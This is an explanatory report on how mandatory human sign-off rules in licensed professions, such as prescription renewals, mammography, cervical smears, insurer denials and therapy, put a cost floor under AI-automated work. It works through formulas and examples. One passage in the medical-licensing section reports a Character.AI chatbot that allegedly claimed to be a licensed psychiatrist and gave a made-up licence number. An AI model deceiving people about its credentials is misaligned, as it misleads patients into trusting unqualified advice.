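# Mandatory Human Sign-Off in Licensed Professions and Its Effect on the Cost of Automated Work

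## What is a mandatory sign-off, and how does it set a minimum cost?

A mandatory sign-off is a formal approval that a qualified person must give before work has legal effect or is eligible for payment. Doctors sign prescriptions, lawyers sign court filings, auditors sign opinions on company accounts and engineers seal drawings. Most of these rules are older than modern AI, and they require the same signature whether software produced the draft in two seconds or a person spent all afternoon on it. As AI takes over more of the drafting, the signer's time makes up a growing share of the service's cost.

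The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, describes a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI program handles prescription renewals. A patient with a chronic condition who is running out of tablets opens a chat with the program. It confirms which drug the patient takes, asks about new side effects, checks for interactions and allergies, and prepares a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. In the pilot's opening phase, a licensed physician must review and approve the renewal before it can go to the pharmacy. Amazon's Health AI assistant also sends renewal requests to a clinician, at the company's primary-care business, One Medical.

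Federal law requires the physician's role in this chain. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the written or oral prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", or as a refill that the prescriber authorised. A drug dispensed on any other basis counts as misbranded. The rule applies however good the recommendation is, so a pharmacist could not act on a program's recommendation alone even if the program never made a mistake. A prescriber can authorise refills in advance, so one signature can cover several trips to the pharmacy. The federal health secretary may also lift the prescription requirement from a drug when public health does not need it, which removes both the sign-off and its cost.

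The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) defended the physician's role by arguing that each refill requires a new assessment of dose, side effects and interactions. Without one, the board said, patients may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years.

### Licence, scope of practice and unauthorised practice

A licence is the state's permission to do work that others may not do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Data on certifications and licenses (CPS)*, distinguishes licences from certifications, which private bodies issue as evidence of skill. A licence comes from a government agency and gives its holder legal authority to work in the occupation. The difference matters a lot for automation because software may well show the skill that a certification attests, but doing better on a test does not give it legal authority.

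Each licence covers a list of acts, which lawyers call its scope of practice. This scope determines who may sign, and therefore how much the signature costs. In health care, the National Governors Association's *Scope of Practice* (2022) describes scope-of-practice policies as specifying the activities and conditions under which a licensed professional may practise. States set these policies, so an act that a nurse practitioner or a pharmacist may perform alone in one state can require a physician in another.

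Doing licensed work without the licence is unauthorised practice, an offence or a civil wrong in most jurisdictions. Section 2052 of the California Business and Professions Code, a typical example, makes it a public offence to diagnose, treat or prescribe for a physical or mental condition without a valid certificate, with penalties that include a fine of up to $10,000 and imprisonment. Advertising such a service without a certificate is also an offence. An operator (the firm or institution that runs an AI service) cannot avoid a rule like this by calling its product software if the product does what the statute describes. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a similar result in North Carolina, where a federal court upheld a state restriction that treated drone operators' maps and models as surveying, which requires a licence.

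### Five kinds of rule

Rinehart's article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sorts the legal privileges of humans into five categories by what the law defines: who may act, whether humans must be involved, who decides, who controls the machine, and who bears responsibility. By the article's count, around a fifth of all jobs need formal certification, before adding the other four categories. The list describes the law well, but a study of costs needs two changes to it. Staffing rules and rules about who controls a machine should be combined, because under both the operator pays for a person's hours however little that person does. Payment rules, which the list omits, should be added because they can have the same effect as a prohibition.

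Some rules allow only a licensed person to act. Rinehart ranks licensing as the strongest form of exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify on its own. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, observes the same in professions where AI already does much of the thinking. A patient still needs a licensed physician to prescribe, a litigant needs a licensed attorney to appear in court, and a builder needs a licensed engineer to sign off on a bridge. How much this costs depends on how much of the work the law reserves for the professional. In the renewal case, the law reserves only the authorisation for the physician, and software may do everything that leads up to it. An Illinois nursing bill goes much further. According to Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, it lists whole tasks that AI may not perform, including nursing assessments,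 care plans and decisions on triage or discharge. Under a rule that broad, the professional spends about as much time on the work as before.

Other rules require a person to be present. The Federal Railroad Administration requires at least two crew members on a US train, except for certain one-person operations it considers safe enough. Rinehart adds the pilot and copilot of a commercial aircraft, and a Rhode Island rule that grocery stores keep one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts. These are not sign-offs in the strict sense, because nobody has to approve a document. Their cost depends on the number of trains or flights, or on the shop's opening hours, rather than on how many decisions software makes. A longer train, for example, spreads the same two wages over more freight.

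A third group requires a person to make the decision that has legal force, though software may recommend one. Health insurance is the most active field. Rinehart counts seven states that in the past year passed laws requiring human involvement in decisions on coverage or reimbursement. A Washington law that Khan cites requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. The law does not require review of approvals, which limits its cost. An insurer whose software proposes to deny one claim in ten pays for review of only that tenth.

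Other rules require a person to certify a piece of work or bear responsibility for it. Corporate officers certify regulatory filings, and broker-dealers must supervise their trading algorithms. In *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) classify such work as "regulatory necessity", with the sign-off on a statutory audit as an example. They separate it from jobs where people remain because AI is not yet capable enough, though they note that a job can belong to both groups. The distinction is useful because better models close a capability gap but do not remove a legal duty. A single signature can also cover a lot of work. An audit opinion covers a year of a company's transactions, so its cost per transaction may be tiny even if the audit takes weeks.

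Under payment rules, a health insurer or public programme may pay for a service only if a clinician performed or supervised it. The automated service stays legal, but the operator cannot bill for it, which has much the same effect as a ban if the operator has no other income.

Several of these rules often apply to the same service. They also vary in how much work the human has to do, and the statutory language is confusing. Khan found state bills that call for "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" and "intervention". A 2025 Virginia law requires only some human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions, which might take a few seconds. A California bill on employment decisions would require a reviewer to corroborate the algorithm's recommendation independently and compile separate evidence about the worker, which could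 take as long as making the decision from scratch. Meaningful review here means review in which the person has the time, information and authority to judge and reject the specific output. Many statutes do not explicitly require that much, and Khan warns that a cursory look can become "an escape clause".

### Per-case review, sampled review and per-system oversight

Cost depends mainly on how often a person has to review the system's work. Under per-case review, a person examines every output before anyone uses it, as the physician does with each renewal. Under sampled review, a person examines only a share of the outputs. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reported that the Utah pilot plans to move from reviewing the first 250 refills to reviewing a 10% sample and then to random audits. Under per-system oversight, the duties apply to the AI system as a whole, and the operator must train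 its staff, appoint an overseer, keep records and watch for faults. Those duties can be expensive, but their cost does not rise in proportion to the number of cases.

A sampling rule can require review of a fixed share of cases, such as 10%, or a fixed number, such as 1,000 audits a year. With a fixed share, the number of reviews rises with volume. With a fixed number it does not, so for a large service the cost per case is about as low as that of per-system oversight. A fixed number also makes good statistical sense, because the precision of an estimated error rate depends mostly on the sample size and very little on the total number of cases. However, audits measure how often the system errs, while per-case review is supposed to stop each error before it reaches a patient or client.

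### The cost of a reviewed case

For an AI service under human review, the average cost of one case is

C = a + s·t·w + F/N

where

- C is the unit cost, in dollars per finished case;
- a is what the AI costs per case, mostly computing;
- s is the share of cases that a person reviews, from 0 to 1 (per-case review means s = 1);
- t is the time that one review takes, in hours;
- w is the hourly cost of the reviewer, overheads included;
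- F is the fixed cost of oversight over some period, say a year;
- N is the number of cases in the same period.

As the AI's cost, a, falls to zero, C approaches s·t·w + F/N. This remainder is the cost floor, which exists because the law requires human time.

As a service handles more cases, the fixed cost per case, F/N, shrinks, but the review cost per case, s·t·w, stays the same. An oversight programme that costs $100,000 a year adds $10 to each case at 10,000 cases a year and ten cents at a million. Review cost per case does not fall in this way because each additional case needs as much review as the first. For a large service, the floor is therefore very nearly s·t·w alone.

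In practice a never reaches zero. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a 2026 paper on when organisations replace people with AI, rejects the idea that AI has zero marginal cost. It separates the fixed expense of developing a model from the recurring expense of running, integrating, maintaining and overseeing it. Newer models also do better when they compute for longer on each problem. As the price of computation falls, an operator can buy more of it for each case, and the bill per case may then hardly move. Both points leave the floor unchanged but mean that actual costs sit somewhat above it.

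In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) similarly describe the whole economy as a race between the cost of automating work, which falls exponentially, and the cost of verifying it, which stays high because it takes human time. In their theoretical model, verification would be scarce even without a statute, because somebody has to check the machine's work before relying on it. A sign-off rule makes one form of that checking compulsory and specifies who must do it.

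### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a professional who costs $200 an hour takes 15 minutes to handle a case without help, which costs $50. With an AI system, preparing the case costs $0.50, and the professional's 3-minute review costs $10. These figures exclude fixed costs.

| Arrangement | AI cost | Human cost | Total per case | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional does all the work | none | $50.00 | $50.00 | none |
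| AI prepares, professional reviews every case | $0.50 | $10.00 | $10.50 | 79% |
| The same after a 13-fold fall in AI cost | $0.04 | $10.00 | $10.04 | 79.9% |
| AI at the original $0.50, review of 10% of cases | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 | 97% |

The 13-fold fall is about one year of progress at the recent pace. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked for the research group Epoch AI the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For a score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The decline also slows after a given level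 of performance is first reached, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

The reviewed service costs about the same whichever rate is right. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5-fold on another. In the example, the bill after a year would be $10.15 at the slower rate and $10.02 at the faster one. At the 13-fold rate, the first year of progress takes 46 cents off the $10.50 bill, and the second takes off less than four cents more. Cutting the share of cases under review from 100% to 10% takes off $9 without any improvement in the AI.

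Better AI can also save money by reducing the number of drafts the reviewer rejects. Suppose the reviewer rejects 5% of the drafts and does those cases by hand, which adds an average of $2.50 per case. That amount shrinks as the drafts improve, but once rejections are rare there is little left to save, and the $10 remains.

If T is the time the full human work takes and the same professional does the reviewing, the largest possible saving is 1 − s·t/T of the original cost, however cheap the AI becomes. With s = 1, a 3-minute review and 15 minutes of full work, the limit is 80%. It rises to 93% if the review takes 1 minute and falls to 33% if it takes 10.

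This assumes that the professional used to do everything, which was never true in many offices. If a junior employee at $50 an hour spent the 15 minutes on the draft and the professional reviewed it for 3, the old cost was $12.50 plus $10. Free AI removes only the $12.50, so the limit on savings drops to 56%. Professions that had already delegated the routine part therefore have less to gain than they would if professionals had done all the work.

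### The limit on volume

Review also limits how many cases can be completed. A professional who did nothing else for eight hours could finish 160 three-minute reviews, compared with 32 cases of full work at 15 minutes each. In general, the daily limit per reviewer is the length of the working day divided by s·t, and a faster model does not raise it. A service with 100,000 renewals a day would need 625 reviewers if every case were reviewed and 63 if 10% were sampled. Actual output per reviewer would be lower than these figures assume, since nobody reviews for eight hours without a pause or a difficult case.

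*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, treats the limited capacity of human reviewers as the central problem. More accurate models do not necessarily relieve it, because they can lead people to submit more work. Where a person remains accountable, using a second AI to check the first does not relieve it either, because that person must then verify the second AI's work. The paper proposes estimating the load that each submission places on reviewers and capping the total load admitted in each period. The cap protects the quality of review but makes some submissions wait.

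A shortage of reviewers can also raise w. The number of licensed professionals changes slowly, so if cheap AI brings in many more cases that need a signature, the people who can sign may charge more. Lovén expects something like this, with the supply of credentials keeping prices up while the marginal cost of the underlying work collapses. His piece is an opinion article with no price data, but the mechanism is ordinary economics, and it means the price a client pays can stay well above the cost floor.

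### When the floor binds

Even without a legal duty to review, an operator would still check some of its cases because mistakes cost money. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the boundaries of companies, calculates the expected liability of an automated action by multiplying its chance of failure by the resulting loss. For contracts, financial settlements and regulatory filings, the result is orders of magnitude larger than the cost of computing, and it grows with the value of the transaction.

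Reviewing a case pays for itself when the expected loss it avoids, d·p·r, is greater than the cost of the review, t·w. Here p is the chance that the AI's output is wrong, r is the operator's loss if the error gets through, and d is the share of errors that a reviewer catches. If r is $10,000, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and a review costs $10 as before, the result depends on how often the AI is wrong. At an error rate of 1%, each review avoids an expected loss of $80, so a sensible operator reviews every case. At one error in 10,000 cases, each review costs $10 but avoids an expected loss of only 80 cents. The break-even point is one error in 800 cases.

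Operators would seldom choose human review for every case or for none, because some cases are riskier than others. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a procedure for a related statistical problem, reaching a valid conclusion at the lowest cost. For each item, the procedure uses the AI alone, a human alone, or the AI first and then a human if the AI's report warrants it. It uses human judgment only when the information is worth the cost. The same logic applies to prescriptions and audits, although they are not hypothesis tests. Without a sign-off requirement, an operator would send the doubtful cases to a person and let the clear ones through.

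A cost floor binds only if the law requires more review than the operator would choose. If the operator would have a professional check every renewal for 3 minutes anyway, a law that requires exactly this adds no cost. If the operator would check only the riskiest 10%, the law accounts for $9 of the $10 review cost per renewal, on average. The law can also add cost by requiring a longer review or a higher-ranking reviewer. If the operator would use a pharmacist at $60 an hour but the law requires a physician at $200, the same 3 minutes cost $10 instead of $3.

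Progress in AI therefore increases the number of cases that are reviewed only because the law requires it. While a model still makes frequent mistakes, the operator would choose to review its work anyway, so the sign-off rule adds little cost. As the error rate falls, the operator would choose to review less, but the legal requirement stays the same, so the law accounts for a growing share of the minimum cost. This change is hard to see from outside because the firm must still review every case, and its accounts do not show what it would have done without the rule.

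A binding floor may still be worth having because the operator counts only the losses it expects to pay. Catalini and colleagues argue that deploying unverified AI can become rational for each firm while the risk falls on everyone else. The patient who spends a year on an outdated drug may never learn of it, let alone sue. Suppose the operator expects to bear $500 of the $10,000 loss in the example. It would then stop reviewing once errors were rarer than one in 40, although review remains worth its cost to patient and operator together until errors are rarer than one in 800. Between those two rates, the rule makes the operator pay for worthwhile review, but below one in 800 the review costs more than it saves. These thresholds assume the reviewer catches 80% of errors. If the reviewer catches only 20%, review stops being worth its cost to patient and operator together once errors are rarer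 than one in 200.

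## Which medical acts must a licensed clinician approve?

Each US state has a medical practice act that reserves diagnosis, treatment and prescribing for people with a licence. California does this through its statute on unlicensed practice. Nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians work under separate acts with narrower scopes of practice.

Pennsylvania is testing whether its medical licensing law applies to a software company. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), the state sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence. One of the company's chatbots had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. The state is seeking an injunction without first proving that any patient was harmed, because the law forbids unlicensed practice itself. No court had ruled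 on the claim when Manatt published its tracker.

### Device clearance and permission to practise

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, and its clearance allows the maker to sell a product for a stated use. A state licence authorises a person to practise and makes that person answerable to a licensing board. A cleared program therefore has no authority of its own to prescribe.

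In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for a product that communicates with patients between appointments and adjusts their medication doses. Manatt describes it as the first clearance of a patient-facing product built on large language models. The software may change doses only within limits set by the patient's clinician. One decision by the clinician can therefore cover many adjustments, so the cost of the clinician's time depends on the number of patients rather than the number of dose changes.

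The federal mammography rules, in the eCFR's *Quality standards*, require FDA authorisation for every device used in mammography. They separately require the physician who interprets the images to hold a state medical licence, so a clinic that buys cleared AI software still needs a licensed physician to interpret them.

States have no comparable licence for software. Slides from the State of Utah on AI in clinical medicine list the lack of a category for systems that behave like supervised practitioners as a regulatory gap. The FDA is still working out its approach. In an August discussion paper, it proposed regulating generative AI according to its autonomy and potential for error (Horowitz, 2026, *States are writing their own playbook as federal health AI rules remain murky*). Such rules would govern the product and would probably leave states to decide who may prescribe.

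### Prescriptions

A prescriber assesses the patient and authorises a drug, a dose, a quantity and a number of refills. When the refills run out, the patient needs a renewal. A renewal generally requires authorisation from a licensed prescriber, and pharmacists typically cannot provide one (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). The Utah pilot concerns renewals.

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, considers prescription renewals a relatively low-risk use of AI, but he told a *Newsweek* conference that a patient's lab results might be a reason to change the dose or stop the drug.

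The federal dispensing rule sets no minimum time for the prescriber's assessment. The annual cost of that assessment depends largely on how many refills the prescriber allows. A 90-day supply with three refills needs one approval for almost a year of treatment, while a 30-day supply without refills needs twelve. At $10 per review, as in the earlier example, the annual cost per patient is $10 in the first case and $120 in the second. Longer authorisations save money without any improvement in AI, but they give the prescriber fewer chances to notice a problem.

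### Mammograms

A technologist takes the mammogram images, and a physician interprets them. Govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, which is federal law, requires a written report "signed by the interpreting physician". FDA regulations also require the report to name that physician and assign the findings to a fixed category, such as "Negative" or "Suspicious". The facility has 30 days to send the results, or seven if they suggest cancer.

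Mammography requires per-case review. AI can mark suspicious areas or sort the images by urgency, but a physician must still interpret each mammogram.

The rules also limit who can do this work, which affects the reviewer's hourly cost. Besides a state licence, a new interpreting physician needs either board certification or at least three months of formal training, plus 60 hours of education in mammography and 240 supervised readings within six months. To stay qualified, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every 24 months, or 40 a month on average. If Congress allowed physicians to read only a sample but kept this minimum, a small clinic might have too few readings to keep its physicians qualified.

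The rules set a minimum number of readings and require the compression device to exert at least 25 pounds of force, but they let the physician decide how long to look at each image. Diagnostic Imaging's *Screening mammography* contrasts the detailed equipment rules with requirements for practitioners that "could be seen as rather lenient". It cites a 2005 Institute of Medicine report that found the quality of interpretation highly variable in the United States. The signature shows that a qualified physician read the mammogram, but it is weak evidence that the reading was good.

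The National Academies' *Saving Women's Lives* (2005) notes that other countries organise breast screening differently. In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram independently, and a third reader or a joint discussion settles disagreements. If AI replaced one of the two readers, the cost of reading could fall by almost half, and a doctor would still examine every case. A Swedish trial has tested a version of this approach. American law requires only one physician, and US clinics generally use only one, so they have no second reader to replace and can save only through faster reading.

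### Cervical smears

The federal rules on Pap tests (cervical smears) set a numerical minimum time, which the law rarely does. They appear in the eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, which covers medical laboratories.

A cytotechnologist, a specialist trained to recognise abnormal cells, usually examines the slide first. If the slide shows abnormal cells, or even reactive or reparative changes, a technical supervisor, normally a pathologist, must confirm the finding and sign the report. A negative report does not need that signature, but a second qualified person must review at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists call negative before the laboratory reports those results. The laboratory selects these cases at random and must include some patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

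The person doing the first examination may look at no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. Eight hours is 480 minutes, so the average cannot fall below

480 ÷ 100 = 4.8 minutes per slide.

The limit falls in proportion for shorter shifts, so someone who examines slides for four hours may do 50. Slides examined at other laboratories count towards the same total. Because 4.8 minutes is an average, a cytotechnologist may spend two minutes on an easy slide and eight on a difficult one. Under the regulation, 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. The technical supervisor must also set a limit for each person based on their accuracy and reassess it at least every six months.

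In *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the FDA, Gutierrez (2016) attributes the 100-slide limit to expert opinion. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012), a cytology consultant, writes that such limits appear intended to give people enough time to examine slides accurately. Gill thought almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the number alone would not be enough.

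Machines have helped with this work for more than twenty years. In 2003 the FDA approved an imaging system that selects the areas of a slide most worth examining, and it approved a second in 2008. The cytotechnologist looks at the selected areas and can call the slide negative if they contain nothing abnormal and the specimen is adequate. Otherwise, the cytotechnologist examines the whole slide, as also happens when the software fails to select any areas. Laboratories initially counted these slides in different ways, so in 2010 the FDA clarified the method:

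| What the cytotechnologist examines | Counts as | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the areas selected by the machine | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| The whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| The selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the College of American Pathologists already allowed some non-gynaecological slides to be counted as half a slide when the cells covered half the area or less.

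The method limits how much time better software can save. Let q be the share of slides that need a full examination after the cytotechnologist has looked at the selected areas. If the software always manages to select some areas, the average count per slide is

0.5 × (1 − q) + 1.5 × q = 0.5 + q.

If 20% of slides need a full examination, each slide counts as 0.7 on average, which allows about 142 slides a day at 3.4 minutes each. At 50%, the machine saves no time under this method, because the average is back to one full slide. Even if no slide needed a full examination, the limit would be 200 a day. For a cytotechnologist who costs a hypothetical $60 an hour, the first examination would then cost $2.40 instead of $4.80, and better software could not reduce it further. Federal rules require laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for automated devices, so a new device could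 have a different figure.

The 4.8-minute floor slows laboratories only if they would work faster without it. Gutierrez summarises a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study of 102 cytotechnologists, in which the median time for a full examination implied a limit close to 100 slides a day. The rule therefore seems to slow the faster workers and make little difference to the slower ones, although people in the study were already working under the limit. A careful laboratory might choose a slower pace anyway. One recommendation in CAP Today is that average productivity should not exceed 70 slides a day, counted by the same method, which is nearly seven minutes per slide over eight hours.

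A state can also set a stricter limit than the federal one. New York's current limit is 80 gynaecological slides a day, or an average of six minutes each, though a laboratory director may raise it to 96 for an experienced person with a good record. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes adopting the federal limit of 100, which would reduce the minimum average time per slide by a fifth without any change in technology.

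### How many new laws name AI

The rules on prescriptions, mammograms and smears apply whether or not a clinician uses AI, but states have recently added laws specific to AI. Manatt counts more than 280 bills on AI in health care in 2026, of which 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. Mondaq's *2025 AI Policy and Health Care Priorities in Review* gives similar figures for the previous year, with more than 250 bills in 47 states and 34 new laws in 21.

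Other counts differ because they define the subject differently. *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (Lattof, 2026), a memo for Colorado's legislature, counts 15 bills in 2023 and 168 in 2025. For 2026, RSM's *Health care AI regulations* cites an American Medical Association count of 250 bills in 34 states.

Most of the new laws do not require a clinician to approve anything. Manatt classifies twelve of the laws enacted in 2026 as chatbot laws, six as laws on insurers' use of AI and seven as laws on AI in clinical care. The sign-off requirements are mainly in the last two groups, but some laws in those groups require only disclosure or consent.

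### Coverage decisions

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. *California SB 1120* (2024), an influential law reproduced in AGORA, limits how they may use AI for this. AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A written denial sent to the provider must include the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number.

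The law does not put approvals under the same restriction. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which read alone could include approvals, but it refers back to the provision on denials and modifications. A separate provision allows the insurer's personnel to approve requests and does not mention a licence. The more natural reading is that software may approve a request but only a clinician may refuse or reduce it. SB 1120 also requires oversight of each system, including periodic performance reviews and access for state auditors.

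Requiring clinician review only for refusals makes them more expensive to process than approvals. Suppose a review costs $30 and the software recommends refusing a $25 blood test. The insurer would save money by approving the test, even if it expected the clinician to agree with the software. For expensive treatments, the cost of review is too small to affect the decision much.

*7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) summarises the newer laws, including one on downcoding, in which an insurer changes a claim to a cheaper billing code and pays the provider less.

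| State | Decisions covered | Human role | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Coverage decisions | AI may not decide alone | October 2026 |
| Colorado | Denials for medical necessity | A qualified professional must review | January 2027 |
| Georgia | Coverage decisions | AI may not be the sole basis | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Downcoding | A person must make or review each decision | January 2028 |
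| Iowa | Denials, delays and downgrades | AI may not be the sole basis | July 2026 |
| Utah | Adverse decisions | The reviewer must use independent medical judgement | January 2027 |
| Washington | Denials, delays and modifications | Only a licensed clinician may deny; AI may not be the sole means of delaying or modifying care | June 2026 |

Manatt adds Minnesota, where a law in force since August prohibits insurers from denying prior authorisation through AI alone.

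The wording of a rule affects both the hourly cost of review and the time it takes. A cursory look might satisfy a rule that AI may not be the "sole basis" for a decision, because the rule does not specify how much a person must contribute. Washington's law allows only a licensed clinician to issue a denial, which raises the hourly cost. Utah's law requires independent judgement, which should take longer.

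Summaries of the Alabama and Georgia laws differ on whether a person must review approvals. Becker's describes the laws as applying to coverage decisions generally, whereas Manatt describes them as restricting denials and other adverse decisions. If Becker's is right, a person must review every request.

### Therapy

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (*Public Act 104-0054*). Its stated purpose is to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy and to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. The bill as introduced banned offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, according to its official synopsis (Illinois General Assembly, 2025).

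Under Illinois' ban on AI therapy, professionals may still use AI for administrative and supplementary support (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy*, 2025). The article also quotes a second aim of the ban, "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers", so the ban could remain in place even if AI therapy proved safe.

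Colorado and Maine followed with similar laws in 2026. According to Manatt, a therapist in either state may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft treatment plans if the professional reviews each one, which could save the therapist some time. Because of the ban on therapeutic communication, a 50-minute session still takes 50 minutes of a therapist's time. Both laws also give the professional general responsibility for all AI-assisted work.

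Vermont's law is less specific about what AI may do, but it requires a mental health professional to review and approve any mental health services. It allows therapeutic software that counts as a medical device if a professional prescribes or recommends it.

Colorado also bars insurers from covering psychotherapy delivered by an AI system, so insurance would not pay for it even if the state relaxed its licensing rule.

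### Medical records

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI with patient records for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits the use, and they review "all records created with artificial intelligence". They must also tell patients about the AI. Civil penalties can reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one.

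The word "all" requires per-case review, even of routine or low-risk records. The statute sets no minimum review time and leaves the depth of review to Texas Medical Board standards. A physician who avoids ten minutes of writing and spends two minutes checking the result still saves eight minutes. The review requirement is written as a condition of using AI for diagnostic purposes, so it is less clear whether it covers a program that only transcribes a visit.

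Texas has stricter requirements for behaviour analysts, who treat behavioural problems. Manatt reports that these analysts must personally review all AI-assisted treatment materials, check that the information is accurate and evidence-based, and document this in the client's file. If the AI suggests a restrictive or punishment-based procedure, the analyst must also consider less intrusive alternatives and record the reasons for the choice.

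Indiana bars providers from using AI to submit an insurance claim without human review, but the reviewer can be anyone involved in preparing the claim. A billing clerk can therefore do the review at a much lower hourly cost than a physician.

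## How do payment rules keep a clinician in the process?

Even where state licensing law lets software perform a clinical act, the operator needs someone to pay for it. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, prices most physician services by the labour and materials they use. This gives clinics a financial reason to keep a physician involved, and can mean that a service provided without one goes unpaid.

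### How Medicare prices a service

Medicare has used the same basic method since 1992. As the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare fee schedule* explains, it measures physician work, practice expense and liability insurance in relative value units. Work units reflect the physician's time, skill and effort. Practice expense covers staff, equipment, supplies and overheads such as rent. A committee of the American Medical Association advises Medicare on the work values. The payment is

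(work + practice expense + malpractice units) × conversion factor

with an adjustment to each component for local costs. The conversion factor is the dollar value of one unit. For most physicians it is $33.40 in 2026 and $32.63 in 2027, according to Kent, in *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*.

Suppose a service has 1 work unit, 0.8 units of practice expense and 0.1 of malpractice. Medicare pays $33.40 per unit in 2026, so the service earns 1.9 × $33.40, or $63.46. If software takes over everything the physician did, the work units fall to zero and the service earns at most $30.06. The payment would probably be lower still, because Medicare distributes overheads partly according to physician work. AMA's *National Advocacy Update* (2026) describes a July proposal to distribute overheads for most services by physician work and clinical labour, and an autonomous program involves little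 of either.

Software costs do not easily fill the gap. Palmer (2026), in *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software*, observes that Medicare is good at estimating the cost of physical items, from a cotton swab to the wear on a CT scanner, but much worse at estimating the cost of an algorithm that predicts cardiac risk from the scanner's images.

The formula can therefore keep a physician in the process even if no licensing law requires one. In the example, the physician's work brings in $33.40. If AI has reduced that work to a 3-minute review, the review costs the clinic $10 at $200 an hour. Removing the physician would save the clinic $10 but lose it at least $33.40, so the clinic has reason to keep the review even if the review never catches an error.

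### Legal but unpaid

Medicare's governing statute defines physicians' services as professional services that physicians perform. Software cannot enrol in Medicare and send a bill, so its maker usually has to sell to a clinic or hospital that can, and a clinician stays in the process because the clinician can bill. The Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, wants states to license AI services as providers. Its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) argues that without a licence, such services can only charge patients cash or sell to existing providers as an aid to their clinicians.

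*Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) reports on a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held with insurers, health systems and developers. It describes a remote programme for treating high blood pressure run by Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Patients measured their blood pressure at home, an algorithm guided treatment, and staff without a clinical licence dealt with the patients, overseen by pharmacists. Although the programme had already replaced expensive labour with cheaper labour, it was difficult to expand, partly because it had no lasting source of reimbursement.

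Fixed payments per patient avoid some of this, since the provider keeps what it saves on labour, but they have not led to rapid adoption. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations whose contracts reward lower total spending. Only a third had adopted digital technology for a common chronic condition, and those that had used it alongside traditional care. Most providers also have contracts with several insurers, and redesigning care for only some of their patients is impractical.

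### The price of a retinal reading

Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices loss of sight, so clinics screen for it with photographs of the back of the eye. A staff member takes the photographs, and a person or a program assesses them. In 2018 the FDA authorised the first autonomous test, IDx-DR, which reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist without anyone interpreting the images.

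Medicare has a separate billing code for each arrangement. The rates come from *2026 retinal imaging CPT codes and rates*, a guide from the retinal camera maker Optos. Dividing each rate by $33.40 gives the total units.

| Code | Who assesses the images | 2026 national rate | Total units | Work units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Clinical staff | $18.70 | 0.56 | none |
| 92228 | A physician | $30.39 | 0.91 | about 0.3 |
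| 92229 | Software alone | $46.76 | 1.40 | none |

The difference in payment between the first two codes, $11.69, is a fair estimate of what Medicare pays for the physician's interpretation. At $200 an hour, that would buy about three and a half minutes of a physician's time.

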